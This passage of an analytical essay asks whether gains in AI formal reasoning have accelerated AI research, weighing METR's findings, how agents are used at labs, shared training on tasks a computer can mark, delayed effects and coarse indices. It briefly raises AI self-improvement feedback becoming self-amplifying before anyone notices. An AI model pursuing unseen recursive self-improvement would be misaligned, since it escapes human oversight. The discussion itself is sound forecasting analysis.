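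The help researchers get from AI also supports this explanation. At OpenAI, agents mostly write code, solve technical problems and monitor experiments. None of this requires proving theorems, and the agents do little of the planning about what to work on. So even if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, formal reasoning was probably not the main cause.

Mathematical scores and Anthropic's index may also have risen together because developers can train a model intensively on any task that a computer can mark. Such tasks include formal proofs, many programming problems and most of the tests in the index. Both could therefore rise without progress in one contributing to progress in the other.

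The effect may also be delayed. The unreleased models in METR's study finished training between July and October 2026, so any contribution they make to research will appear mainly in later models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone notices. But delay can't remain an acceptable explanation indefinitely, because it could excuse any lack of acceleration. If the mathematical ability of the 2026 models matters a great deal for AI research, progress should speed up visibly during 2027, by more than extra computing power can explain.

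The measures are coarse. When an index rises 15 points a year, doubling that rate for three months adds less than 4 points. Claude Mythos Preview alone stood almost 6 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, so a recent doubling would be hard to distinguish from one unusually good model. A modest effect of formal reasoning on AI research could therefore go undetected. An explosion already well under way would be obvious on any index, since a tenfold acceleration would add about 34 points in the same three months.
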